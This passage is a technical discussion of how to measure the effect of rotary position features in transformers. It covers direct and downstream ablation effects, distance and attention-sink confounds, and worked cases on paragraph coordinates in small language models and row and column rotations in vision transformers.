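The two are easy to separate with a rotation. During the "on" run, the experimenter stores every head's queries and keys as they are before rotation. Afterwards, the same queries and keys get their rotations again with the paragraph index held constant, and softmax turns the new scores into weights. This requires no second pass through the network. It gives three values for each pair of tokens:

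- s₁: inputs from the "on" run, feature on
- s₂: inputs from the "on" run, feature off
- s₃: inputs from the full "off" run, feature off

The direct effect of switching off the feature is s₂ − s₁, and the downstream effect is s₃ − s₂. The two add up to the full difference, s₃ − s₁.

The four-key example shows why both comparisons are useful. With the head's inputs held fixed, removing the rotation raises its weight across the boundary from 0.12 to 0.50. Suppose the altered layers below produce slightly different keys, so that in the full "off" run the scores across the boundary are 3 instead of 4 and the weight is 0.27. The plain on/off comparison then shows a rise of 0.15, which combines a rise of 0.38 from removing this head's rotation with a fall of 0.23 from the changed inputs. In another case, the changed inputs might produce the whole rise in a head that hardly responds to its own rotation.

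The split can be checked numerically, because the downstream effect must be zero in the first layer and the direct effect on scores within a paragraph must be zero in every layer. Any score change within a paragraph is therefore a downstream effect.

The split depends on the order of the two steps. Taking the inputs from the "off" run and switching the feature back on for one head will usually give a different direct effect. If the two measurements differ widely, the feature and the inputs interact, and no single division of the effect between them is correct. One also cannot rebuild the full "off" run by adding up effects measured one component at a time. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the effect of removing an attention head and a feed-forward block at once with the sum of the effects of removing each alone, in three cases from a pretrained model,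 and found no rule for the sign of the difference.

When the position feature is an added vector, only the first layer has a direct effect in this sense, because heads in later layers receive the vector only through their inputs.

Downstream changes are easy to over-interpret. When researchers remove part of a network, later parts often seem to compensate, which suggests a backup that switches on when needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied four language models judging statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They moved the signal in these neurons in steps from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer, rather than deleting it, and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each step.

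Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and nearly in proportion to the size of the step, and 52 of these opposed the signal. On this account, they already opposed it in the intact network, and removing the signal only makes that visible. Most of the components were single neurons, but seven of the ten attention heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 Small, an older language model, behaved the same way. So a late head that attends more across paragraphs in the "off" run may be applying its usual weights to unusual inputs rather than taking over a lost function.

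A single "off" run can't distinguish these possibilities, but runs at intermediate strengths provide more evidence. For a rotation, the experimenter can multiply every paragraph index by one half, although this produces fractional coordinates that never occurred in training. A curved response is not by itself a sign that something switched on, because a rotation's direct effect is not linear. In the four-key example, half strength means a rotation of 30 degrees and a score of 3.46 across the boundary. The weight across the boundary is then 0.37, whereas the midpoint between 0.12 and 0.50 is 0.31.

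### Distance

Tokens in different paragraphs are usually further apart than tokens in the same paragraph, and many heads attend less to distant tokens. An attention map can therefore show a bright block for each paragraph even if the network does not represent paragraphs.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-sized models on strings from artificial grammars. The strings had nested phrases, like the clauses of a sentence, and ran to hundreds of tokens. They gave the models only the tokens and wanted to know whether the last token of a phrase attends to the ends of neighbouring phrases. But the attention weights depended mainly on distance, even in models with added position vectors, and a head that attends more to nearby tokens will also attend more to nearby phrase ends. They note that the finding might be meaningless without a correction for distance.

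Their correction has two steps. For each layer l, head h and distance p, they averaged the attention weight over all texts and all pairs of tokens p apart. They then subtracted that average from each individual weight:

Ā(l, h, p) = average of A(l, h, i, j) over all pairs with i − j = p

B(l, h, i, j) = A(l, h, i, j) − Ā(l, h, i − j)

A positive B means that token i attends to token j more than this head usually attends over that distance. B peaked at tokens exactly at the end of a phrase and fell off quickly for the tokens around them. It was higher still when both tokens were phrase ends, and highest when the two ends were neighbours. Comparing phrase ends with the surrounding tokens is a good check for a leftover distance effect, which would be unlikely to change so sharply from one token to the next.

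The correction doesn't account for the query's place in the text. Under a causal mask, later tokens divide their attention among more tokens, so weights at the same distance tend to be larger early in a text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) points out that the sum in the softmax denominator depends on the query's place in the text whatever the scores are. *Behind RoPE* (2025) found that the mask alone produces position-dependent attention patterns, even in a simulated transformer without parameters or position encoding. It is therefore safer to match pairs on the query's place in the text as well as on distance. An "off" run of a masked model also still contains position information, because the mask supplies it.

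An on/off comparison removes part of the distance problem, since each pair of tokens is the same distance apart in both runs. But switching the feature off may affect near and distant pairs differently. The useful measure is therefore the on/off change in attention for pairs that cross a paragraph boundary, minus the change for pairs within a paragraph at the same distance.

Pairs of tokens need to be compared at exactly the same distance, because pooling them into broad distance ranges can reverse the result. Xiang, whose measure corrects the logarithm of attention for distance, at first pooled pairs this way. For Wikipedia articles, with all pairs up to 256 tokens apart in one range, attention to the neighbouring paragraph appeared 0.11 higher on the log scale than attention within the paragraph, although it was lower at every individual distance from 1 to 256. The sign reversed because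 pairs across a boundary were 184.5 tokens apart on average, while those within a paragraph were 167.0 apart. For Python code, the two averages differed by only 0.4 tokens, and pooling caused little error.

Xiang then compared pairs only at exactly equal distances, and used a combination of distance and paragraph gap only if it had at least 2,000 pairs. This shortens the range of distances that can be compared, because the longest paragraph in the Wikipedia texts has 465 tokens and there are no within-paragraph pairs beyond that distance.

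### Averaging over heads

Averaging over all heads can hide the effect completely. If one head out of 64 reduces its weight across a boundary by 0.38 and the rest don't change, the average falls by 0.006. If two heads change in opposite directions, their changes can cancel out.

There is evidence that position can be this concentrated. In *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on the artificial task of working out roughly how far apart two trigger words were in each input. They then zeroed the output of one head at a time. In the model with RoPE, zeroing one particular first-layer head cut accuracy by about 60 per cent, while zeroing any other head made almost no difference. They repeated the experiments with five seeds.

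Models retrained with RoPE in only one or two heads stayed close to the best accuracy, so one or two heads are enough for this task. The concentration also depends on the design. Adding ordinary position vectors at the input spread the work over more heads in the first layer, though a dominant head appeared again deeper in the network. In a variant where every head has both a rotated and an unrotated part, no single head was indispensable, and accuracy was still 88.3 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for plain RoPE.

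Gu and colleagues regard the pattern as specific to RoPE on tasks that need position, because it did not appear in a model without position encoding or in a RoPE model trained to count trigger words. The model without position encoding is weak evidence because it solved only 3.5 per cent of the distance problems, so an ablation could hardly lower its accuracy. The counting model is the better control. The findings from two trigger words may also not carry over to ordinary text, where a paragraph index could serve many purposes in many heads.

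Still, the result justifies calculating every measure separately for each head and publishing the full distribution across all heads, not only the values for those that changed most.

### The first token

In many language models, a large share of the attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head.

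An attention sink on the first token can distort a paragraph test because that token lies across a boundary from every later paragraph. Suppose the four-key example has a fifth key, the first token of the text, which scores 7 in both runs and is counted with the other paragraph. The weight across the boundary is then 0.91 with the feature on and 0.92 with it off, so there is almost no difference between the runs. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 restores the original values of 0.12 and 0.50.

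This assumes that the sink stays in place when the feature is turned off. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested something close to this with ordinary RoPE. They took 100 stretches of Wikipedia text, each 64 tokens long, and rotated the first token's key as if the token were at another, randomly chosen position. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. The figures are the percentage of heads with a sink.

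| Model | Normal rotation | Random rotation of the first key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4 | 75.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.4 | 15.3 |

In Llama-3.2-3B and three of the other models, the sink barely depends on the rotation of the first key. In Mistral, however, the share of heads with a sink more than quadrupled, so the rotation matters in that model. The threshold also makes the measure coarse, because a head whose weight on the first token drops from 0.9 to 0.4 still counts as unchanged. Kiya and colleagues did not change the queries, so they don't claim to have ruled out RoPE altogether.

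They tested whether the sink at the first token comes from the causal mask, which forces that token to attend only to itself. When they forced the 16th token to do the same, a sink appeared there too. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 0.1 to 74.2 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. It also rose in the other four models, though only to 15.1 per cent in Mistral. The mask stays in place when a paragraph rotation is switched off, so sinks of this kind should appear in both runs.

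The identity of the first token also affects the sink. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text, and *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports that moving the marker from position 0 to position 8 moved the sink with it. When Kiya and colleagues moved the marker to the 16th place in Llama-3.2-3B, they found a sink there in 43 per cent of heads, but 89 per cent still had one at the first token. Both runs should therefore keep the marker in its normal place.

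Switching the feature off by deleting added position vectors may also remove the first-token sink. If that happens, the attention that went to the first token will spread across the attention map. For models with added position vectors, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to three things acting together: a constant that the network adds to its queries, the way the first feed-forward block transforms the position vector, and the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink.

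The remedy is to report the weight on the first token separately and calculate the paragraph measures on the rest. Baherwani and colleagues, who compared attention before and after a model learned a task, went further and discarded every head whose weight on the first token rose for all queries. Checking only whether the first token had the largest weight missed heads that were still becoming sinks. Discarding every head whose first-token weight rises is risky in an on/off test, because a head that attends to the previous paragraph when the feature is on, and to the first token instead when it is off, would be among the best evidence that the network uses the feature.

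## A worked case: paragraph coordinates in a small language model

In experiments published in September 2026, Xiang tested paragraph coordinates by editing trained networks, supplying false coordinates, and training control networks on meaningless labels. Networks trained on real coordinates attended less across paragraph breaks than within paragraphs, which is consistent with their using the paragraph index. Networks trained on random paragraph labels showed a reduction too. The two kinds of network differed only in the size of the reduction, and only in two of the three collections of text.

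### The encoding and the networks

Because the paragraph, sentence and token indices in Xiang's hierarchical rotary encoding each have their own planes, the attention score is a sum of three parts:

score(i, j) = paragraph part + sentence part + token part

Each part depends only on the difference between the two tokens in the corresponding index. Suppose a token at (3, 2, 4) attends to an earlier token at (2, 5, 9). The earlier token is one paragraph back, but its sentence index is 3 higher and its token index is 5 higher. Only the paragraph part shows that it comes earlier in the text.

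The networks have 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a context of 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 16 texts each, or about 82 million tokens at most. Xiang used three corpora: Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), web pages (OpenWebText) and Python code. In the code, a "paragraph" is a block of lines between blank lines and a "sentence" is a single line.

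Xiang trained several kinds of network on each corpus with the same settings and three random seeds. The table gives their average loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Network | Position information | Code | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reading order only | 2.385 | 5.383 | 5.593 |
| No paragraph channel | Sentence and token | 2.504 | 5.480 | 5.718 |
| True labels | Paragraph, sentence and token | 2.383 | 5.411 | 5.622 |
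| Random labels | Random paragraph labels, true sentence and token | 2.507 | 5.437 | 5.669 |

The loss is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. When the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the probability of the correct token is typically about 10 per cent lower.

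On code, the plain network predicted about as well as the one with true paragraph labels, and on the other two corpora it did better by about 0.03 nats. So at this scale the paragraph index did not improve prediction over ordinary reading order. The rest of Xiang's experiments test whether the network that has the index still relies on it.

### From 64 attention patterns to one number

Xiang's measure starts by averaging the attention weight for each pair of tokens over all heads and layers. The next step takes the logarithm and subtracts a straight line fitted to distance:

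D(i, j) = ln Ā(i, j) − (a + b |i − j|)

Here Ā is the averaged weight, and a and b are the fitted intercept and slope. A negative D means the pair gets less attention than its distance alone would predict.

For the edits to single paragraph breaks, Xiang then put D on a scale between two anchors taken from unedited text. One anchor is the average for pairs within a paragraph and the other is the average across real paragraph breaks:

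β = (D after the edit − D within) / (D across − D within)

β is 0 when D equals its within-paragraph anchor and 1 when D equals its average across real breaks. For example, if D is 0.2 within paragraphs, −0.6 across real breaks and −0.4 after an edit, then β is (−0.4 − 0.2) / (−0.6 − 0.2), or 0.75.

Attention is lower across real breaks, and a fall in β means that attention across the break has increased.

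### False merges and false splits

Xiang compares a false merge (two neighbouring paragraphs given one number) with the real break it erased, which has a β of 1 by definition, and a false split (part of a paragraph given a new number) with ordinary sentence breaks inside a paragraph. The reported changes give these values of β:

| Corpus | Real break | After a false merge | Sentence break | After a false split |
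|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1 | −0.30 | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Web pages | 1 | −0.30 | 0.16 | 1.07 |
| Code | 1 | −2.77 | −1.85 | 1.52 |

None of the 95 per cent intervals for the changes includes zero. In Wikipedia articles, a false split, which numbers part of a paragraph as a new one, reduces attention about as much as a real break does, and the interval for β runs from 0.99 to 1.14. In the three corpora, false splits fall between the 58th and 62nd percentiles of responses at individual real breaks. So most of the reduction at a real break seems to come from the paragraph number rather than the change in wording that usually accompanies a new paragraph.

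Merging two paragraphs raises attention across the erased break above the within-paragraph average (β = −0.30), possibly because the sentence index still restarts at the old break. After a merge, the opening sentences of the two original paragraphs have the same paragraph and sentence numbers, so neither index separates them.

The much larger values for code aren't comparable with the others. An ordinary line break in code has a β of −1.85, far outside the range from 0 to 1. This suggests that the two anchors for code are close together, in which case dividing by the gap between them would inflate every change. Xiang's intervals are also widest for code, where the interval for the effect of a merge runs from −4.5 to −3.2.

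The networks without a paragraph channel serve as a check on the procedure, because they never receive the paragraph number and falsifying it cannot affect them. Xiang found no meaningful response in these networks. The network trained on random labels did respond, but in every corpus it responded markedly less than the one trained on true labels. That difference is better evidence that the network uses paragraph position than the response alone.

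### Replacing the whole paragraph index

Xiang substituted three false indices throughout each text (an evenly spaced grid, random labels and a constant), and all three also raised the trained network's loss.

| Corpus | True | Evenly spaced | Random | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.383 | 2.480 | 2.641 | 2.720 |
| Wikipedia | 5.411 | 5.479 | 5.562 | 5.758 |
| Web pages | 5.622 | 5.683 | 5.720 | 5.922 |

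The order is the same in every corpus and for every seed. Setting the channel to a constant raises the loss by 0.30 to 0.35 nats, so the correct token typically gets a probability 26 to 29 per cent lower. Xiang argues that if the network did not use the channel's content, a constant would raise the loss no more than any other false number.

That argument is weak because setting the paragraph coordinate to a constant also removes most long-range order. When the token at (3, 2, 4) attends to the one at (2, 5, 9), the key appears to be three sentences later in the same paragraph, which the causal mask prevents in normal text. Some of the 0.30 to 0.35 nats must come from this.

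The network retrained without a paragraph channel has a higher loss than the one with true labels, by 0.12 nats in code, 0.07 in Wikipedia articles and 0.10 in web pages. Those differences are between a fifth and just over a third of the increase in loss from replacing the paragraph index with a constant in a network trained to use it. A network trained without the index can evidently learn to compensate for much of its absence.

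The difference between the true index and the grid is smaller, at 0.06 to 0.10 nats, but more informative about real breaks, because the grid keeps a rough long-range order. Some of this difference may still come from the mismatch between the grid's breaks and the sentence index, which restarts at the real breaks.

To test whether any change of coordinate would raise the loss as much, Xiang trained another set of networks on the grid and then gave them the true paragraph index. Their loss rose by only 0.015 to 0.040 nats. Xiang takes the asymmetry as a sign that the first networks had learned something about paragraphs. The result fits that reading, but it could also come from a difference between the swaps, since switching to the true index brings the paragraph and sentence indices into agreement, while switching to the grid makes them disagree. The grid-trained networks may also have depended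 less on their paragraph channel.

### What random labels do to attention

The strongest control in the study is the network trained on random labels from the start. To compare it with the true-label network, Xiang measured how attention changes with the number of paragraphs between two tokens. At each exact token distance, Xiang subtracted the average D for pairs in the same paragraph from the average for pairs one paragraph apart, two apart and so on. Xiang then combined the results across distances, giving more weight to distances with more pairs, and fitted a parabola. The parabola's lowest value is the depth of the reduction.

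| Corpus | Depth with true labels | Depth with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −0.772 | −0.238 |
| Wikipedia | −0.481 | −0.220 |
| Web pages | −0.305 | −0.326 |

The depths are differences in log attention, so −0.772 means about 46 per cent of the attention that a pair at the same distance would get within one paragraph, and −0.238 means about 79 per cent.

The second column shows that this architecture reduces attention across paragraphs by 20 to 28 per cent even with meaningless labels. The reductions in the first column are therefore not enough on their own to show that the model uses real structure, even though they appear in all three corpora, with distance controlled and confidence intervals well away from zero. The evidence for real structure is the further reduction in code and Wikipedia articles, where the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two columns excludes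 zero. For Wikipedia articles, that interval runs from −0.34 to −0.17.

In web pages the random-label network has the slightly deeper reduction, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to +0.09. Xiang treats this as unresolved, not as evidence that the two are equal. Networks trained on true labels had lower loss than those trained on random labels for every seed in all three corpora, by 0.047 nats on average in web pages. So true labels improved prediction in web pages, but the depth of the attention reduction did not show this.

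Meaningless labels reduce attention, which Xiang describes as a generic reaction to having the extra channel. That is plausible, because two tokens with the same label get no relative rotation, and a query and key that point roughly the same way match best without it.

The causal mask may also contribute. In a pair that crosses a paragraph break, the query must be in the second paragraph or later, while same-paragraph pairs can also have queries in the first. Later queries tend to have smaller weights, and Xiang matches pairs on distance but not on the query's place in the text, so some reduction could appear even in a network with no paragraph information. Measuring the depth in the plain network, using the true paragraph breaks, would show how much, but Xiang compares depths only for the networks with true and random labels.

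### Paragraph information in the random-label network

The random-label network is also less ignorant of paragraphs than its name suggests. Xiang trained probes on the residual stream to detect whether a token and the one before it belong to the same paragraph. Fewer than 2 per cent of such pairs straddle a break, so the score is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of pair and gives 0.5 for guessing. These are the results after the last layer:

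| Network | Code | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Random labels | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| True labels | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The probe finds the real paragraph breaks far more easily in the network with random labels than in the plain network, even though the labels contain no information about those breaks. The information probably comes from the sentence index, which restarts at every real break in both kinds of network. If so, the control removes the paragraph number but still lets the network detect the breaks. The comparison then measures what the number adds for a network that can already detect new paragraphs, which could be one reason the gap disappears in web pages.

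The advantage of true labels over random ones is consistent across seeds only in code. In the last layer for Wikipedia articles, the advantage is 0.098 with one seed, 0.001 with another, and -0.020 with the third, where random labels do better.

### Other influences on the depth

An exploratory test shows how much the depth depends on the overall distribution of attention. Xiang took one trained network per corpus and blocked all attention across paragraphs to the 5 per cent of tokens that contributed most to the measure. In Wikipedia articles, the depth went from −0.481 to −0.001. Blocking attention across paragraphs to randomly chosen tokens, enough of them to remove the same number of token pairs, also shrank it, to −0.090, so the first result doesn't show that a few important tokens are responsible. In web pages, blocking random tokens changed the depth from −0.305 to +0.034, which would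 mean more attention across paragraphs than within them.

Softmax probably explains much of this. When some keys disappear, the weights on the remaining ones rise, and they rise most for queries that had put a lot of weight on other paragraphs. Those queries also account for many of the cross-paragraph pairs in the measure. The depth can therefore change a lot even if a head still responds to paragraph numbers in the same way.

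The shape of the curve has no settled explanation either. In web pages, the reduction is greatest for tokens about 2.6 paragraphs apart and then weakens. In code, it is greatest at 5.5 or 3.4 paragraphs, depending on the type of curve fitted, and in Wikipedia articles the data do not determine where it is greatest. Xiang shows that one simple account cannot produce such a dip, namely an attraction that fades with paragraph distance added to a suppression that grows with it. The rotation itself may explain the dip, because a plane that turns by one radian per paragraph, the fastest rate in standard RoPE, points the opposite way after about three paragraphs and then starts to come back.

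Xiang also looked for a property of the texts that would predict which corpus has the deepest reduction. Neither paragraph length nor the persistence of vocabulary from one paragraph to the next predicted this reliably. The closest match was similarity in meaning between neighbouring paragraphs, which is highest in code and lowest in web pages. But three corpora can be ordered in only six ways, so an irrelevant property would match by chance one time in six. Within each corpus, the reduction is also shallower for paragraphs that resemble their neighbours more, which is the opposite of the pattern across corpora.

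### How far the evidence goes

The networks are small and predict prose poorly. A loss of 5.6 nats on web pages is equivalent to choosing among roughly 280 equally likely tokens. A model that predicts this badly has probably learned little about how one paragraph relates to the next, so a larger one might use the index more, or differently. The code networks predict much better, with a loss equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and they also show the clearest difference between true and random labels. One code corpus and two prose corpora are too few to tell whether that difference is connected to better prediction.

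Three seeds per condition is also thin, and the confidence intervals for depth cover variation between documents but not between training runs.

Averaging over 64 heads affects the negative result more than the positive ones. A drop to 46 per cent of the usual attention is large enough to show in the mean. But in web pages, a few heads could respond strongly to true paragraph numbers without visibly changing the mean. Xiang's data could settle this if the depth were available for each head.

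The straight-line correction for distance matters for some results and not for others. It assumes that log attention falls steadily with distance, which is doubtful for rotary models. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found heads that attend to one exact offset, and a straight line would fit those badly. For the depth results this makes no difference, because they compare pairs at the same distance and the fitted line cancels:

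[ln Ā(across) − (a + bd)] − [ln Ā(within) − (a + bd)] = ln Ā(across) − ln Ā(within)

The merges and splits have no such protection when they are placed on the scale between the two anchors, because pairs across real breaks are usually further apart than pairs within a paragraph. If the line fits badly, the anchors shift, and so does every β. This may partly explain the odd values in code.

The only measurement connecting attention to the network's output is the validation loss, averaged over all tokens. It shows that false paragraph numbers make predictions worse, but not whether this happens mainly just after paragraph breaks or throughout the text. Xiang also did not test a task that depends on keeping paragraphs apart, such as answering a question about a person described in one paragraph when the next describes someone else.

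## A worked case: row and column rotations in image models

Xiang changed the paragraph index in every head and layer at once, so the experiment doesn't show where in the network the index has its effect. In October 2026, Mannes and colleagues published experiments with narrower edits to trained image models, removing the rotations for one axis, a range of layers or a single head. Removing the row rotations everywhere wiped out row information and left most column information in place. Removing all rotations from the first half of the network did less lasting damage, because the second half restored much of the missing structure.

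### Patches and planes

These models cut a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, arranged in 14 rows and 14 columns. Each model has 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11, and each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. In the larger models, every attention layer has 12 heads. The 64 entries of a query or key form 32 planes. 16 of these planes rotate by an angle proportional to the patch's row, and the other 16 by an angle proportional to its column.

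The attention score is the sum of a row part and a column part. Suppose a patch at row 3, column 4 attends to one at row 9, column 4. The columns are equal, so only the row planes have a relative rotation. If the experimenter sets the rotations in those planes to the identity, the head scores the second patch's key as if that patch were also at row 3, column 4.

This clean split depends on the design, which Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, call axial. They also proposed a mixed version, in which the angle of every plane combines the row and the column:

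angle = θ_row × row + θ_column × column

A mixed model has no separate row planes to remove, but giving every patch the same row number would still isolate the effect of the column, just as giving every token the same sequence index in LaneRoPE isolates the effect of token order. *A Circular Argument* (2025) attributes grid-like attention patterns to the axial design, so horizontal and vertical bands in a heat map may partly reflect how the designers assigned planes to rows and columns.

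Mannes and colleagues tested four networks with axial rotations and no other position signal. Two, called NAVER-B and NAVER-S here, are a base-sized and a small model from the release by Heo and colleagues. A third, reg1-gap, is the same size as NAVER-B but was trained with a different recipe. These three classify images. The fourth, DINOv3, was trained without labels and has no classifier, so its classification accuracy can't be measured.

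### Separating position from image content

If a network represents where patches are, neighbouring patches should have similar internal vectors. The spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC) measures this over all 19,110 pairs of patches:

SSDC = rank correlation of similarity(i, j) with −distance(i, j)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two patches' vectors, and distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. SSDC is near 1 if closer patches are consistently more similar and near 0 if similarity is unrelated to distance.

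Neighbouring patches often look alike, since a patch of sky usually has more sky beside it, so SSDC can be high even without a position signal. Mannes (2026), who introduced the measure in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, found an SSDC of 0.57 to 0.64 in untrained networks with no position signal. Shuffling the patches' vectors among the places on the grid before block 0, while each place keeps its own position signal, removes this effect. A piece of sky may then get the rotation for the bottom row. Neighbouring places no longer hold similar content, so any remaining structure must come from the position signal. Networks trained without a position signal fell to an SSDC near zero under this test.

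Networks that had position vectors but were trained with the patches reshuffled at every step did the same. By contrast, Xiang's random-label networks, a similar control, still reduced attention across paragraphs.

In the October study, all SSDC figures and probe results come from shuffled images. The probes predict a patch's row or column from its vector, and chance accuracy is 7.1 per cent. Because shuffled images are unlike any of the networks' training images, these measurements show only what the rotations can write into the residual stream. Accuracy on ordinary images is needed to tell whether it matters.

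### Removing one axis

The table gives the percentage of patches that the probes located correctly from the vectors entering block 4. Most of the structure has formed by that point.

| Network | Row probe: intact | Rows off | Columns off | Column probe: intact | Rows off | Columns off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVER-B | 65.5 | 7.8 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 7.8 |
| reg1-gap | 69.7 | 7.8 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 7.6 |
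| DINOv3 | 75.4 | 8.2 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 8.3 |
| NAVER-S | 36.0 | 7.8 | 31.0 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 7.9 |

In all four networks, removing one axis's rotations reduces that axis's probe accuracy to about chance and changes the other's by at most 7 points. In three of them, removing the column rotations raises the row probe's accuracy.

To test whether removing any 16 planes, half the total, would do similar damage, Mannes and colleagues removed a random set of 16 from two networks. Neither probe fell to chance in either network. In NAVER-B, the row and column probes dropped to 40.5 and 42.0 per cent. In DINOv3, the row probe dropped to 41.2 per cent, while the column probe rose to 85.0. They tested only one random set, and its planes did not turn at the same speeds as the row or column planes. Still, the control shows that the loss of one whole axis depends on which planes are missing.

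The same control shows that a fall in SSDC does not measure how much position information is gone. In NAVER-B, SSDC falls from 0.469 to 0.159 with the rows off and to 0.234 with the columns off, but the random planes bring it down to 0.050. The random edit therefore looks like the most destructive of the three by SSDC, even though both coordinates remain partly readable after it.

The probes can recover a patch's row and column even though rotations supply only differences in position between patches, and nothing directly marks a patch as being in row 3. Mannes and colleagues traced this ability to the edge of the image. At block 4, the probes were right for 95 to 100 per cent of border patches but only 14 to 56 per cent of central ones. Blocking attention to the extra tokens that receive no rotation still left border accuracy at 72 to 91 per cent. The network evidently works out rows and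 columns from differences, perhaps because a patch in the top row has no patches above it. The information the probes read therefore depends on both the rotations and several layers of attention, and it can disappear if either fails.

### Switching off only the early blocks

With every rotation off, SSDC is at most 0.018 at block 4 in the four networks. If only blocks 0 to 5 lose their rotations, the structure is missing at first and then returns. By the input to block 11 it has recovered to between 50 and 71 per cent of its intact level, on a scale where 0 is the network with all rotations off. Mannes and colleagues varied the range of blocks in two networks:

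| Rotations off in blocks | NAVER-B | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 0–5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0–8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 4–7 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 6–11 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 4–11 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Switching off the rotations in the first three blocks of NAVER-B causes no loss of structure at the end of the network. Those blocks may still use position, with later blocks compensating when their rotations are off. The first and second halves of the network also overlap in what they contribute. In DINOv3, rotations in the first six blocks alone produce 0.85 of the structure and rotations in the last six alone produce 0.50, for a total greater than 1.

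The last row shows the opposite problem, which is that an edit to late blocks can remove structure that early blocks have already built, at least in some networks. When rotations are left on only in blocks 0 to 3, NAVER-B builds most of its usual structure in those blocks but has almost none left by block 11. DINOv3 keeps nearly two thirds.

Language models can recover in a similar way. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer of a language model causes another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that such repair is widespread but imperfect. In rotary image models, some of the apparent repair is probably work that the later blocks do even without the damage, since attention in the intact NAVER-B keeps adding spatial structure up to block 7.

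How much returns also depends on the measure. When Mannes and colleagues removed just one axis from blocks 0 to 5, the probe for that axis recovered only 21 to 47 per cent of its intact level. The recovery in accuracy is incomplete too:

| Classifier | Intact | Off in blocks 0–5 | Off everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVER-B | 84.6 | 70.5 | 38.8 |
| reg1-gap | 83.9 | 56.3 | 29.5 |
| NAVER-S | 81.3 | 48.7 | 24.0 |

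NAVER-B avoids about two thirds of the damage from a full removal, but NAVER-S avoids less than half. Some of the damage in NAVER-S may not come from missing position. It scored 53.4 per cent with shuffled rotations in blocks 0 to 5, nearly 5 points better than with no rotations in those blocks, which suggests that leaving queries and keys unrotated is itself disruptive in NAVER-S. NAVER-B scored 3.4 points worse with shuffled rotations than with none.

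Anyone who switches off a feature in part of a network should therefore measure at every layer, starting just after the edited range. A measurement inside the range shows the immediate loss, and one at the end shows what the rest of the network could restore. When comparing attention maps, note that the rotations are on in both runs from block 6 onwards, so any difference between the maps there is a downstream effect of the earlier edit.

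### One head at a time

Mannes and colleagues also tested which heads restore the structure. They switched off all rotations in blocks 0 to 5, then restored them from block 6 onward in all but one head at a time. The network's top rebuilder was the head whose missing rotations lowered SSDC at block 11 the most.

They fixed that choice before measuring each head's effect on classification. The last three columns give the loss in percentage points when one head has no rotations in blocks 6 to 11.

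| Classifier | Top rebuilder | Its cost, early rotations off | Next costliest head | Its cost, early rotations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVER-B | Head 6 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| NAVER-S | Head 2 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| reg1-gap | Head 7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

In all three classifiers, accuracy fell most when the rotations were switched off in the chosen head. The classifiers have 12, 6 and 12 candidate heads, so random choices would pick the top head in all three about once in 864 tries. The drop was only about a point larger than for the second head in each classifier, and the standard errors of the drops reach 0.36 points in NAVER-B and 0.46 in NAVER-S, so the exact order is less certain than those odds suggest. A run on 5,000 other images gave similar drops for the chosen heads, at 4.4, 8.8 and 5.8 points.

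This is good evidence that SSDC identified heads that matter to the classifier when early position is missing, but much weaker evidence about the network in normal use. With the early rotations on, removing the same heads lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points, and in each classifier, removing at least one other head lowered it slightly more. An experimenter who tested heads only in the intact network would have had no particular reason to choose head 6 in NAVER-B.

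With the early rotations off, the rotations in a few heads even lowered accuracy. Removing them from head 10 in NAVER-B raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and removing them from head 4 in reg1-gap raised it by 1.6. Neither edit raised accuracy in the intact network. This fits the idea that late heads keep applying their usual weights to unusual inputs, which sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't.

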